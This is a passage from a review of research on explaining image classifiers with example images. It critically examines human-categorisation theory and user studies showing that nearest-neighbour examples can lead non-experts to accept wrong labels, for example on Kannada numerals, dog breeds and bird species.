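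To use labelled examples, a person has to infer the query's label from theirs. Everyone believes that similar things tend to share a name, and this belief is not specific to any task. But to apply it to two handwritten symbols, a person also has to know which similarities matter. Three labelled neighbours give the value of $f$ at three points, and the person has to supply the rule for inferring its value at the query. So although the theorem does not strictly cover true-labelled examples, its conclusion that people need task-specific intuitions still largely holds.

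### How experts know the limits of a class

Fingerprint examiners are a good group in which to study this rule because they usually compare prints from fingers they have not seen before. They cannot remember how a particular finger tends to print, but they can know how much two impressions of one finger may differ and how closely prints from two different fingers may resemble each other.

In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, Searston and Tangen (2017) compared 16 Australian police examiners, with an average of 12.5 years' experience, with 16 undergraduates. Each screen showed 40 fingerprints, 39 with one common pattern (such as a loop) and one with another (such as a whorl), and participants had to click on the odd one out. The examiners found it on 92% of screens and the students on 32%, in about the same time. The comparison task used upside-down faces,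 which are unfamiliar to most people, with one woman among 39 men or the reverse. The examiners were right 74% of the time and the students 61%, but this difference was not statistically reliable, and the examiners took almost twice as long.

In another experiment, new groups of the same size saw pairs of prints for 400 milliseconds and judged whether they came from the same finger. The examiners scored 0.78 and the students 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With upside-down faces, the scores were 0.59 and 0.57. Searston and Tangen conclude that the examiners draw on stored knowledge of prints rather than better vision in general. This experiment supports that conclusion only weakly, because the examiners' advantage with prints was not reliably larger than their advantage with faces.

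*Jack of all trades, master of one* (2024), a later study with a larger sample, found that some of the skill carries over. It tested 85 forensic examiners who specialised in faces, fingerprints or firearms. They did best in their own field but also outperformed novices in the others. Experience in comparing images may therefore help somewhat with an unfamiliar script, though much less than being able to read it.

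Practice also changes what people look for. According to *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (2021), fingerprint examiners search efficiently for features that help to identify a print, but not for less useful features or for features in scrambled images. A novice who compares a query with its neighbours has not learned which features are useful, and may give as much weight to the thickness of a stroke as to a gap that changes which digit it is.

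*Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (2014) suggests that experts can write down only part of this knowledge for others. Examiners can name patterns and details they rely on, but much of the processing they have learned through practice is probably implicit. A caption under the neighbours might therefore point out the relevant gap or loop without giving a non-expert a sense of how far either can vary.

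### Memory for examples and memory for averages

Psychologists have two classic accounts of how people store a class. In prototype theory, people form a summary of its typical features and compare new cases with it. In exemplar theory, they remember individual cases and compare new ones with those. Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014), in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans*, apply exemplar theory to experts. On their account, a radiologist recognises an abnormal X-ray by its similarity to earlier ones, and often acquires this sensitivity without trying to.

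There is evidence for both accounts. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which 108 people learned to sort cards about fictional individuals into two clubs or neither. In a test afterwards, they classified each club's prototype most accurately, even though half of them had never seen it, and were less accurate the further a card was from its prototype.

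An experiment from 1978 supports exemplar theories. The items were geometric forms with four features, each with two possible values. The prototype of class A was 1111. The training item 1110 shares three features with this prototype, and 1010 shares two. A theory that adds up typical features therefore predicts that 1110 is at least as easy to classify as 1010. But 1110 differs by a single feature from one other A item and two B items, whereas 1010 differs by a single feature from two A items and no B items. People classified 1010 more accurately, so similarity to individual items, including those from the other class, mattered more than similarity to the prototype.

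Exemplar theory also has a mathematical form, the Generalized Context Model, which Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, use to predict how people learn. It gives the probability that a person assigns a new case $x$ to class A instead of class B:

$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{\Bigl(b+\sum_{i\in A}e^{-c\,d(x,x_i)}\Bigr)^{\gamma}}{\Bigl(b+\sum_{i\in A}e^{-c\,d(x,x_i)}\Bigr)^{\gamma}+\Bigl(b+\sum_{i\in B}e^{-c\,d(x,x_i)}\Bigr)^{\gamma}}$$

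Each remembered example contributes similarity, which shrinks with its distance $d$ from the new case at a rate set by $c$. The constant $b$ represents irrelevant memories. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how consistently the person chooses the class with more total similarity. A low $\gamma$ represents someone who retrieves only a few examples from memory, so chance plays a large part in the decision.

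Suppose a non-expert knows only what the screen shows about the two classes, and it shows three A examples, each at a distance of 0.1 from the query, and no B examples. With the values that Patil and colleagues fitted to earlier data ($b=5.07$, $c=2.96$, $\gamma=4.80$), the model predicts that the person will choose A about 85% of the time. Adding one B example at the same distance lowers this to about 75%. The calculation does not use the query's true class, so the prediction is the same whether A is right or wrong. The fitted values come from judgements of line length, so the percentages should not be taken as forecasts for images. The useful prediction is that similar examples from one class should make people more willing to accept that class, and a contrasting example should make them less willing.

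Prototype theory predicts that a person who has only a typical member of a category for comparison will tend to doubt the label of any unusual image, whether or not the label is right.

### Clear cases and borderline cases

Borderline examples confine the boundary to a narrower range, which was the previous section's geometric argument for showing them. Patil and colleagues tested how well such examples teach. Participants learned to sort horizontal lines into two classes, short and long. Class membership near the boundary was partly random, so even the best possible classifier would have been wrong on 21.6% of the test lines.

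Patil and colleagues first used the Generalized Context Model to calculate which 20 training lines would suit two simulated learners, one with limited memory retrieval and one with practically unlimited retrieval. For the unlimited learner, any set works perfectly if its innermost pair of examples is equally far from the boundary, one on each side. For the limited learner, the best set is two tight clumps far from the boundary, because examples close to it are easily confused. The table shows the predicted error rates.

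| Training lines | Limited retrieval | Unlimited retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outward from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random sample | 33.2% on average | 26.2% on average |

The researchers then trained 600 people, each on one of the four kinds of set, and tested them on 60 lines without feedback. People performed like the limited learner. Those trained on distant clumps or spread-out lines did about equally well, and better than the other two groups. Those trained on lines near the boundary did worst, even compared with those trained on a random sample with some misleading labels. Poor eyesight was not the reason, because 97% of participants could tell which of the two borderline lines was longer when they saw them side by side.

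Hornsby and Love (2014) report a similar result for medical images in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*. They taught people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous, training one group only on relatively unambiguous images and another on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a mixed test but had difficulty with images very unlike those in its training. Clear cases therefore teach people the main difference between two classes but prepare them less well for unusual members.

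The argument for borderline examples could still hold despite these results. The learners had to remember their examples and later apply them to new cases, whereas someone reading an explanation sees the examples and the query together, so the memory confusion that makes borderline training less effective should matter less. However, the learners knew that length was what counted, and an English speaker has no such guide to a borderline *mūru*. For a non-expert who will use a classifier repeatedly, it seems sensible to begin with clear cases and introduce borderline ones once the person knows what to look for. Neither study tested that order, although Patil and colleagues suggest it as a possibility for future work.

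In both studies, people also learned from members of both classes. The results therefore do not support showing only clear cases of the predicted class, and they support showing ordinary nearest neighbours even less. When a query is ambiguous, its nearest neighbours tend to be borderline cases too. If they all come from the predicted class, the display resembles the least successful kind of training, but without examples from the other class.

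### The examples that people make and choose

Researchers can also ask people to produce explanatory examples instead of rating ones that a program selected. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, using MNIST digits that a neural network had misclassified. They told 42 participants the correct label and the network's label for each image, for instance that the network had labelled a 5 as a 3. Participants then created a counterfactual example by editing the image with an on-screen pen and eraser so that the network would label it correctly. A pilot with five people used doodles of everyday objects.

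Delaney and colleagues compared these edits with the output of four algorithms for the same images. The best-known algorithm looks for an altered image $I'$ that minimises

$$\bigl(b_t(I')-p_t\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\lVert I-I'\rVert_1$$

where $I$ is the original image, $b_t(I')$ is the probability that the network gives to the desired class, $p_t$ is the probability wanted, and the last term adds up the changes to all the pixels. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily those changes count. The result lies just across the model's boundary and may look no different from the original to a human eye. The other three algorithms add conditions that keep the image realistic, and one of them also pulls it towards a prototype of the desired class. People went further than the algorithms did. They made larger changes to meaningful parts of the digit, and the results were closer to prototypes of the correct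 class.

Delaney and colleagues infer that people prefer explanations that resemble prototypes to ones close to the boundary. The experiment only partly supports this. Participants did not choose between explanations, and they could not see the network's boundary, so a large correction was the safest way to get the label changed. They were also expert readers of digits. Their edits show what a competent person regards as a proper 5, but they don't show whether someone who cannot read the digits would learn more from such an image. The findings do count against the assumption that people find the smallest change the most natural explanation.

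Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to imagine training new staff, who knew nothing about the classes, to recognise species of alien. The members of each species formed a continuous series between two quite different-looking creatures, and participants could pick one, two or three of them as examples. With one choice, people most often took the creature in the middle of the series (26.4% of trials), followed by the two at the ends (12.5% each). With two choices, the most popular selection was both ends, and with three it was both ends and the middle. The chosen creatures were further apart than randomly selected ones would have been, by 22.5% of the whole range with two choices and 33.8% with three.

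Qiu and colleagues then looked for a rule that would reproduce these choices. Picking the most typical members did poorly when people could choose more than one. A better rule picks the set $S$ that represents the whole class most fully, by adding up how similar each of the $N$ members is to the closest chosen example:

$$R(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\in S}\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

In several comparisons, the match improved further when the rule also rewarded differences between the chosen examples. People who set out to teach a class thus choose examples that show its range, which a non-expert does not know. Three nearest neighbours of a query would usually score badly under this rule, because they resemble one another and leave most of the class uncovered.

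Nobody tested whether trainees learned more from these selections, and the participants saw no other species while choosing. A trainee who studied the two ends and the middle would know how varied a species can be, but could still mistake a similar-looking creature of another species for a member.

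## Experiments in which people rate a classifier's answers

The Generalized Context Model predicts that similar examples from one class make people more willing to accept that class as the answer, whether or not it is right. Researchers at University College Dublin have tested a close version of this prediction by asking people how much they agree with a classifier's labels. They first used digits that everyone could read, then a script that the participants could not read, and then changed how they chose the examples.

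### Familiar digits with and without neighbours

*Play MNIST For Me!* reports two experiments, with 165 and 184 participants, who rated a network's labels for handwritten Arabic digits from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Some participants saw each digit with its nearest neighbours, which a twin system had retrieved from the network's training data. A control group rated the labels without these explanations.

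The neighbours made wrong answers seem slightly less wrong. In the first experiment, wrong answers received a mean rating of 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without them. In the second, the means were 1.40 with neighbours and 1.24 without. Ratings of right answers did not change.

All four means lie below 2, so participants as a group still rejected the wrong labels. But a mean could rise by 0.2 because one person in five moved from 1 to 2 and still thought the label was wrong, or because one person in twenty moved from 1 to 5 and was completely convinced that it was right.

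People who can read a 6 still soften towards the label "0", perhaps because seeing zeros that look like sixes helps them begin to understand the mistake, and some of that understanding affects their ratings of correctness. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (2021), the longer journal account, Kenny, Ford and colleagues report three experiments in which participants rated how reasonable each answer was as well as how correct. They say the neighbours made errors seem "less incorrect".

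Participants also rated the system as a whole. Showing neighbours made no difference to these ratings, but trust fell as the classifier's error rate rose, which the researchers varied between 3% and 60%. The conference paper puts the start of the decline above an error rate of 4%, and the journal article puts it at 3%. These thresholds deserve little weight, because at those rates a participant saw only one wrong answer, and the rating depends heavily on which image that was.

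In a later study of feature highlighting, published in 2023, Kenny and colleagues asked 163 people the same five-point question about photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each participant saw 24 misclassifications and 8 right answers. Every misclassification came with a nearest neighbour. For half of the misclassifications, one box also marked the region that had mattered most to the network, and another marked the matching region of the neighbour.

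The boxes had an effect only on a few ambiguous images, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets of photographs, the mean rating of these errors rose from 2.83 without boxes to 3.04 with them. This is weak evidence, because the researchers used the ratings themselves to identify the ambiguous images, and the result is significant only in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.036). A higher rating for the pot pie was also not unreasonable, since the picture did contain lemons. Everyone saw a neighbour, so the experiment does not repeat the comparison made with the digits.

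### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

People who can read a digit can check its label themselves. In a 2022 experiment, Ford and Keane had the same 96 people rate a classifier's answers for Arabic digits and Kannada numerals, so that participants could not read half of the items. Half of the participants rated the Arabic digits first and half rated the Kannada numerals first, and the order made no difference.

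Participants saw 21 symbols from each script, 12 that the network had labelled correctly and 9 that it had labelled incorrectly. The network was about 96% accurate on both scripts, so Ford and Keane had to run it several times to collect enough errors. They matched the two sets of symbols using a measure of structural similarity between images, so that the Kannada symbols and their neighbours would be no further from their class average than the Arabic ones. Before each block, participants saw the average image of every class with its name and learned that people write the symbols in different ways. They then rated each label for correctness and each set of three neighbours for helpfulness.

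The table gives the mean ratings, the share of answers that participants identified as right or wrong, and the mean time they spent on each screen.

| Script and answer | Correctness rating | Identified as what it was | Helpfulness rating | Seconds per screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, right | 4.80 | almost 100% | 4.77 | 11.54 |
| Kannada, right | 4.26 | 90% | 4.37 | 13.26 |
| Kannada, wrong | 3.15 | 43% | 3.71 | 15.43 |
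| Arabic, wrong | 2.15 | 77% | 3.49 | 15.38 |

With the unfamiliar script, ratings of both right and wrong answers moved towards the middle of the scale, but ratings of wrong answers moved about twice as far. Their mean of 3.15 was just on the "right" side of neutral. Participants could still tell the two kinds of answer apart to some extent, since they rated right Kannada answers more than a point higher than wrong ones.

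Ford and Keane's percentages leave out neutral ratings, because they count a 4 or 5 as "right" and a 1 or 2 as "wrong" but don't count a 3. The 96 participants gave 1,152 ratings of right answers in each script. Leaving out the neutral ratings removed 8 of these for the Arabic digits and 55 for the Kannada numerals, so the percentages for right answers are based on 1,144 and 1,097 ratings. With the neutral ratings included, the figure for right Kannada answers would have been 86% instead of 90%.

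For wrong answers, Ford and Keane give percentages without counts, and how they treated the 3s matters more. If they again excluded the 3s, participants endorsed the wrong label in 57% of the remaining Kannada ratings. If they included them, the 57% also counts everyone who could not decide. A mean of 3.15 is compatible with either reading. The difference is important because a 3 is arguably the best response from somebody who cannot read the script, and an undecided person could still ask for help.

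Participants spent about two seconds longer on wrong Kannada answers than on right ones, and as long on them as on wrong Arabic answers, which suggests that they did not accept the Kannada errors without thought. Ford and Keane write at one point that people accepted these errors quickly, but in their own figures these screens had the longest response times of all. Participants may have noticed that something was wrong without knowing how to interpret it. However, the times cover both ratings, so some of the delay could come from deciding how helpful the neighbours were.

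After each script, participants answered eight questions about their trust in the system and eight about their satisfaction with it. Neither set of answers differed significantly between scripts, although participants noticed fewer of the classifier's errors on Kannada numerals, which might have led them to trust it more. Their uncertainty about the script may have offset this effect, but the questionnaires do not show whether it did.

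Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours helped people judge right answers in the unfamiliar script but not wrong ones. The design supports neither claim, because every participant saw neighbours with every symbol. The gap between 77% and 43% measures the effect of being able to read the script. Without neighbours, the same people might have identified 30% or 60% of the Kannada errors.

An experiment with another kind of image gives some idea of what the missing group might have done. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) recruited 1,200 lay people to sort photographs of wild bees into three easily confused species. In the middle part of the experiment, participants saw the label a network had given each photograph. Two of the six groups also saw the three most similar training images that the network had put in the same class, chosen by a different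 measure of similarity for each group. The table shows how often participants gave the same label as the network when the network was wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreement with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Label only | 47.3% |
| Label and the network's confidence | 52.3% |
| The same, with visual concepts marked as relevant or not (two methods) | 47.7% and 45.3% |
| The same, with three similar training images (two methods) | 63.0% and 69.1% |

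The fairest comparison for the training images is the group that saw the label and the confidence, because the example groups saw those too. Against that group, the images raised agreement with wrong labels by 11 and 17 percentage points. Chiaburu and colleagues report no significance test for these figures, which are based only on the photographs, out of 45, that the network misclassified. Their participants also chose a label instead of rating one. Still, the result is in the direction expected from the geometric argument and the Generalized Context Model, and the effect is much larger than the one found with familiar digits.

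People would probably accept some of the Kannada errors even without seeing any examples. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), participants judged sentences that were impossible to classify and saw the labels an invented classifier gave them, eight of which were wrong and two right. They agreed with the classifier 67% of the time, while someone who always gave the correct label would have agreed 20% of the time. Participants said they tended to go along with the classifier when in doubt, and people judging unfamiliar numerals are in doubt most of the time.

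### Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection

If neighbours mislead because they resemble the query too closely, showing more typical members of the predicted class might help. Ford and Keane introduced a method based on this idea, Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection, in 2025. It identifies which parts of an image matter for each class, then selects training images that are typical in those parts. It uses two existing techniques, LIME, which hides patches of an image and records how the network's answer changes, and SAGE, which estimates how much a feature contributes across a whole collection of images.

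1. For 1,000 training images of each class, LIME tests 500 versions of the image with different patches altered and picks out the patches that matter most to the answer.
2. The method combines these results for each class and keeps patches that recur often or in much the same place.
3. SAGE neutralises each remaining patch and measures how far the network's confidence changes across the class. Patches with little effect drop out.
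4. The method sorts the rest into seven clusters by shape, keeps the highest-scoring patch from each cluster and removes near-duplicates. Each surviving patch becomes a mask, a grid with a 1 for every pixel inside the patch and a 0 for every pixel outside it.
5. It builds the class prototype, the pixel-by-pixel median of the training images.
6. When the network has classified a query, the method ranks the training images of the predicted class by how far they depart from the prototype within the masks, and shows the three that depart least.

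The ranking in the last step uses a loss, a number that is low for suitable examples. For a candidate image $N$ and the prototype $P_c$ of the predicted class $c$, it is

$$L(N)=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl\lVert M^i\odot(N-P_c)\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M^i$ is the *i*-th mask, and the symbol $\odot$ means that the two grids are multiplied pixel by pixel, which sets everything outside the mask to zero. The double bars with the exponent square the remaining differences and add them up. Ford and Keane used up to seven masks and set the weight $\rho$ to 1. (Its value cannot affect the ranking, since it multiplies every candidate's loss by the same amount.)

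For example, suppose an image has three pixels, the prototype is (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), and a single mask covers the first two pixels. A candidate with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) has a loss of 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, and one with values (0.7, 0.1, 0.8) has a loss of 0.2² + 0² = 0.04. The first candidate ranks higher even though its third pixel is very different from the prototype's, because that pixel lies outside the mask.

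The query is not part of this calculation and influences the result only through the class that the network assigns to it. Ford and Keane describe the method as ranking all training images of that class. If it does, every symbol that the network labels *nālku*, the Kannada four, comes with the same three examples. But they also mention an earlier stage, in which the twin system retrieves candidates from the predicted class by their closeness to the query. If that stage passes on only part of the class, the query also affects which images are available to rank. Ford and Keane do not give the number of candidates.

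In the user study, 98 native English speakers rated the labels of 36 Kannada numerals, and half of the labels were wrong. Ford and Keane chose six classes that the network often confused. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours from the twin system, and the other saw examples from the new method.

| Measure | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rating of wrong answers | 2.83 | 2.49 |
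| Correctness rating of right answers | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of judgements that were correct | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Share of judgements that were mistaken | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Seconds per item | 15.68 | 12.93 |
| Helpfulness rating for wrong answers | 3.27 | 3.11 |

The ratings of wrong answers differed by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and the ratings of right answers were not visibly worse. Helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

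The shares of correct and mistaken judgements add up to 0.86 and 0.87, so about one rating in seven was presumably a neutral 3. The shares combine ratings of the classifier's right and wrong answers, so it is hard to tell how many errors people caught. If both groups recognised 86% of the right answers, as participants did in 2022 when neutral ratings are included, the group that saw ordinary neighbours identified roughly 44% of the errors and the group that saw more typical examples roughly 54%. On this estimate, a person in the second group caught about two more of the 18 errors than a person in the first, but still missed or was unsure about eight.

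It is less clear what produced the improvement. On a poster about the method, Ford and Keane say it helps by showing "what the predicted class should look like". The prototype also shows that, and computing it takes only a median for each pixel, whereas the method's first step requires half a million altered images per class. The study did not include a group who saw the query next to the prototype. If such a group had done equally well, the masks and the selection of real examples would be unnecessary for this purpose, but worse results would be evidence that people need to see several real members of a class, with some of their natural variation. A group who saw three random members of the predicted class would also have been informative.

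Participants may have responded faster simply because the examples were repeated. With 36 items from six classes, each participant saw each class about six times. If the method returns the same three examples for a class each time, participants would soon have recognised them and had less to look at, while those shown ordinary neighbours saw new images on nearly every screen.

Prototype theory predicts that people will doubt unusual symbols even when the network has labelled them correctly, and the average ratings could also hide this effect. Ratings of right answers stayed at 4.33, but Ford and Keane do not report how typical those 18 symbols were. If most were neatly written, participants had little reason to doubt them. A stricter test would use correctly labelled symbols that look as odd as the mislabelled ones.

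### Helpfulness ratings and error detection

In the 2022 experiment, participants rated the neighbours of wrong answers slightly more helpful for Kannada than for Arabic numerals (3.71 against 3.49), although they caught far fewer of the Kannada errors. Across the four kinds of item, the helpfulness ratings were in the same order as the correctness ratings, with right Arabic answers highest and wrong Arabic answers lowest. Ford and Keane suggest that people may find an explanation helpful simply because they can easily see that the answer is right.

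The wording of the question may contribute to this. Participants could take "helpful" to mean that the neighbours support the label, or that they let the user judge it. If someone who reads Arabic digits sees a 6 labelled "0" next to three zeros, the neighbours give little support for the label but make the error fairly easy to see. A participant who takes "helpful" in the first sense will give this explanation a low rating even though it revealed the error. The 2025 results fit this account, since the examples that helped people reject wrong answers received, if anything, lower ratings for helpfulness. A designer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to adopt the better method.

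Studies of other kinds of explanation have found similar gaps. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier work in which people preferred and trusted one decision aid although they performed worse with it than with another. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants received explanations they could act on, "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information, or no explanations. Average error in the test was highest with placebic explanations (3.05, compared with 2.87 with none and 2.52 with actionable ones), but satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly between the groups.

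One remedy is to combine the two measures. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a study in which 32 people judged a program's verdicts on product images, some of which showed defects. It counts an explanation as misleading when a participant rates it as helpful but reaches the wrong conclusion about the program's answer. Participants found the explanations from two of the methods at least partly helpful in 84.2% and 81.7% of cases. But the first method misled them in 3.1% of cases, while the two methods it was compared with misled them in 11.7% and 18.4%. Ford and Keane collected both ratings for every symbol, so the same count could show how often participants in their Kannada study accepted a wrong label and also rated the accompanying neighbours highly.

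An experiment with language models shows another way to test whether explanations inform people or only persuade them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates a model's answers to mathematics and science problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. With an argument for each answer, the figures rose to 75% and 58%. With arguments for and against, they were 68% and 47%.

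The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, while the two-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Neighbours from the predicted class resemble a one-sided argument, and adding a contrasting example would make the display more like a two-sided one. The analogy is limited because a picture, unlike an argument, doesn't give reasons. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

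### Error rates, materials and replications

A rating measures how correct an answer seems to someone who faces no consequences for agreeing with it. In the Dublin experiments, ratings changed with the examples and with the person's knowledge of the script. The experiments do not show what people would do if they had to act on the label or could leave the decision to someone else.

The share of errors is another reason for caution. In the two Kannada experiments, the classifier's answers were wrong 43% and 50% of the time, though the network used in the first was about 96% accurate. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. But participants who repeatedly see doubtful answers may become more suspicious than users of an accurate classifier would be, and the experiments with Arabic digits showed that trust falls as errors increase.

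The share of errors also affects how often a user's doubts are justified. In the 2022 experiment, participants rated about 9.5% of right Kannada answers as wrong. Suppose they also rated 43% of the wrong answers as wrong, counting neutral ratings in the total. With 9 errors among 21 symbols, 77% of the answers they doubted would then have been wrong. If people responded in the same way to 1,000 answers from a 96% accurate classifier, they would doubt about 17 of the 40 wrong answers and 91 of the 960 right ones, so only 16% of their doubts would be justified. In practice they would probably become less suspicious, and so doubt fewer right answers but also miss more errors. An increase in doubt about right answers that is too small to notice in the mean ratings could therefore matter more in use than the gain in detected errors.

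All the numerals were clean, centred images of single symbols, and Ford and Keane note that their method may work less well on natural photographs, where typical features are harder to isolate. Even within one script, the choice of symbols strongly affects the ratings. Kannada errors explained with ordinary neighbours received a mean rating of 3.15 in 2022 and 2.83 in 2025. The two experiments used the same general kind of explanation but different symbols, classes and shares of errors, and the difference of 0.32 between them is almost as large as the 0.34 that Ford and Keane attribute to their new method. Their comparison within the 2025 experiment remains sound because both groups rated the same symbols, but figures from different experiments should not be compared directly.

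Both papers also contain discrepancies. The 2022 paper refers to six classes of Arabic digit but lists five, and it gives two different standard deviations for the response times to right Kannada answers (7.79 and 5.79). The 2025 paper reports 98 participants, but the degrees of freedom in its main tests imply 100. These discrepancies would not reverse a result as large as the difference between the two scripts. They matter more for the 2025 study, where the effects are smaller and the exact composition of the groups could change the results somewhat.

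No other group appears to have repeated either Kannada experiment. *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a doctoral thesis, covers work with the same two collections of numerals and proposes another way of adapting the neighbours, the Altered Neighbours Method, but it comes from the same university, University College Dublin. The experiment with bees comes closest to independent support for the claim that neighbours make non-experts accept more errors. The only evidence from ratings so far that more typical examples reduce this acceptance comes from the 98 participants in the 2025 experiment.

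## Experiments in which people accept or reject a classifier's answer

An accept-or-reject task, unlike a five-point scale, has no middle option for participants who cannot decide. Most experiments with this task use photographs of animals. Anyone can see what is in such a photograph, but few people can name the exact species or breed.

### Nearest neighbours compared with heatmaps

Nearest neighbours did well in an early large experiment of this kind. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether 320 lay people could tell if a neural network had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged labels on pictures from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 classes of animals and everyday objects, and the rest judged labels on pictures of dogs from 120 breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence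 in it. Some groups also saw a heatmap, which highlights regions of the picture, and one group also saw the three closest training images from the predicted class.

With ImageNet, people who saw neighbours judged 76.08% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.06% to 73.85% for three kinds of heatmap and 72.44% for the confidence score alone. With the dog images, neighbours made people less accurate, at 57.20% compared with 61.71% for those who saw only the confidence score.

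These totals are hard to interpret because two thirds of the labels were wrong. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group that judged dogs. Half of the errors were ordinary, and the researchers produced the other half by altering photographs slightly to make the network fail. The results for unaltered photographs are more informative.

| What participants saw | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
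|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| The same, with a heatmap (GradCAM) | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| The same, with three nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Neighbours helped people accept right ImageNet labels and reject wrong ones. With dogs, they made people more willing to accept labels, whether right or wrong. The photographs suggest that errors were easier to see with ImageNet. When the network called a bee eater a lorikeet, the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the query lacked. When it confused two similar breeds of dog, the neighbours looked almost the same as the query. The contrast was sharpest for errors that the network made with low confidence, where neighbours raised the rejection rate from 79% to 89% with ImageNet and lowered it from 67% to 56% with dogs.

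Before every question, all participants, including those in the groups without neighbours, read a short definition of the predicted class and looked at three random training images of it that the network had classified correctly with at least 90% confidence. The experiment therefore measures what nearest neighbours add for someone who has just seen fairly clear members of the class. For dogs, adding neighbours did harm, which fits Ford and Keane's later finding that typical examples mislead people less than close ones do.

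Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who used neighbours scored 76.67%, and the five who used heatmaps scored 68.00%. Lay participants had scored 76.08% with neighbours and 72.58% with heatmaps, so there is no sign that knowing how the explanations worked helped, although eleven people are too few to rule it out.

### Over-acceptance of wrong bird species

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a similar experiment with photographs of 200 bird species. One classifier labels a photograph by a vote among its 20 nearest training images, and participants saw up to five of the images that had voted for the winning species. Another classifier re-ranks the 50 nearest images by comparing small patches of them with patches of the photograph, and its explanation draws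 boxes around the five best-matching pairs. A separate group saw this classifier's examples without the boxes, and a control group saw only the label and confidence of an ordinary network. About 60 people used each of the four displays, and half of the answers they judged were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 89.9% | 41.2% |
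| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| Examples chosen by matching patches | 92.7% | 38.8% |
| The same kind of examples, with the patches boxed | 86.0% | 53.5% |

(The 96.3% and both figures in the third row are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.)

Participants who saw nearest neighbours accepted 66.8% of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was 64.75%, almost the same as the control group's 65.50%, so the neighbours mainly changed which mistakes people made. These examples had determined the classifier's answer, unlike neighbours retrieved after the fact, but this did not help participants notice the errors. A later paper by the same group gives 81.5% as the rate of accepting wrong bird labels in this experiment, but that is the acceptance rate for all answers, right and wrong.

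Drawing the boxes made more difference than changing the examples. With boxes, people rejected 53% of the wrong answers, compared with 39% without them, but they also rejected more of the right ones. A box shows non-experts which parts to compare, which they may not know if they cannot identify birds. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also suggest that some boxes fell on the background, which may have made people doubt the classifier whether or not it was right.

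The same study also tested ImageNet photographs, and neighbours did not help there either. Participants who saw only a label and confidence score were right 81.56% of the time, compared with 75.76% for those who saw neighbours. In both parts of the study, however, the groups judged different classifiers, whose errors may not have been equally easy to spot. The 2021 experiment used one network throughout, so its comparison between displays is fairer.

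### Explanations made of image parts

Some classifiers compare parts of a photograph with small patches of training images. Each patch, called a prototype, comes from one real image and is not an average of its class. ProtoPNet learns ten patches for each bird species, finds the region of the photograph that best matches each patch, and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree works through a decision tree, checking at each branch whether a particular patch is present.

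In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people one answer at a time with such an explanation and asked how confident they were that the answer was right. Fifty people recruited online judged each system. They believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's right answers and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants shown heatmaps did no better, believing 67.2% of the wrong answers about birds with one method of producing the heatmaps and 57.6% with another.

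One reason may be that classifiers measure similarity differently from people. Participants also rated how well each patch matched the photograph, and for ProtoTree their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). A person who thinks a match is poor cannot tell whether the model has made an error or just measures similarity differently.

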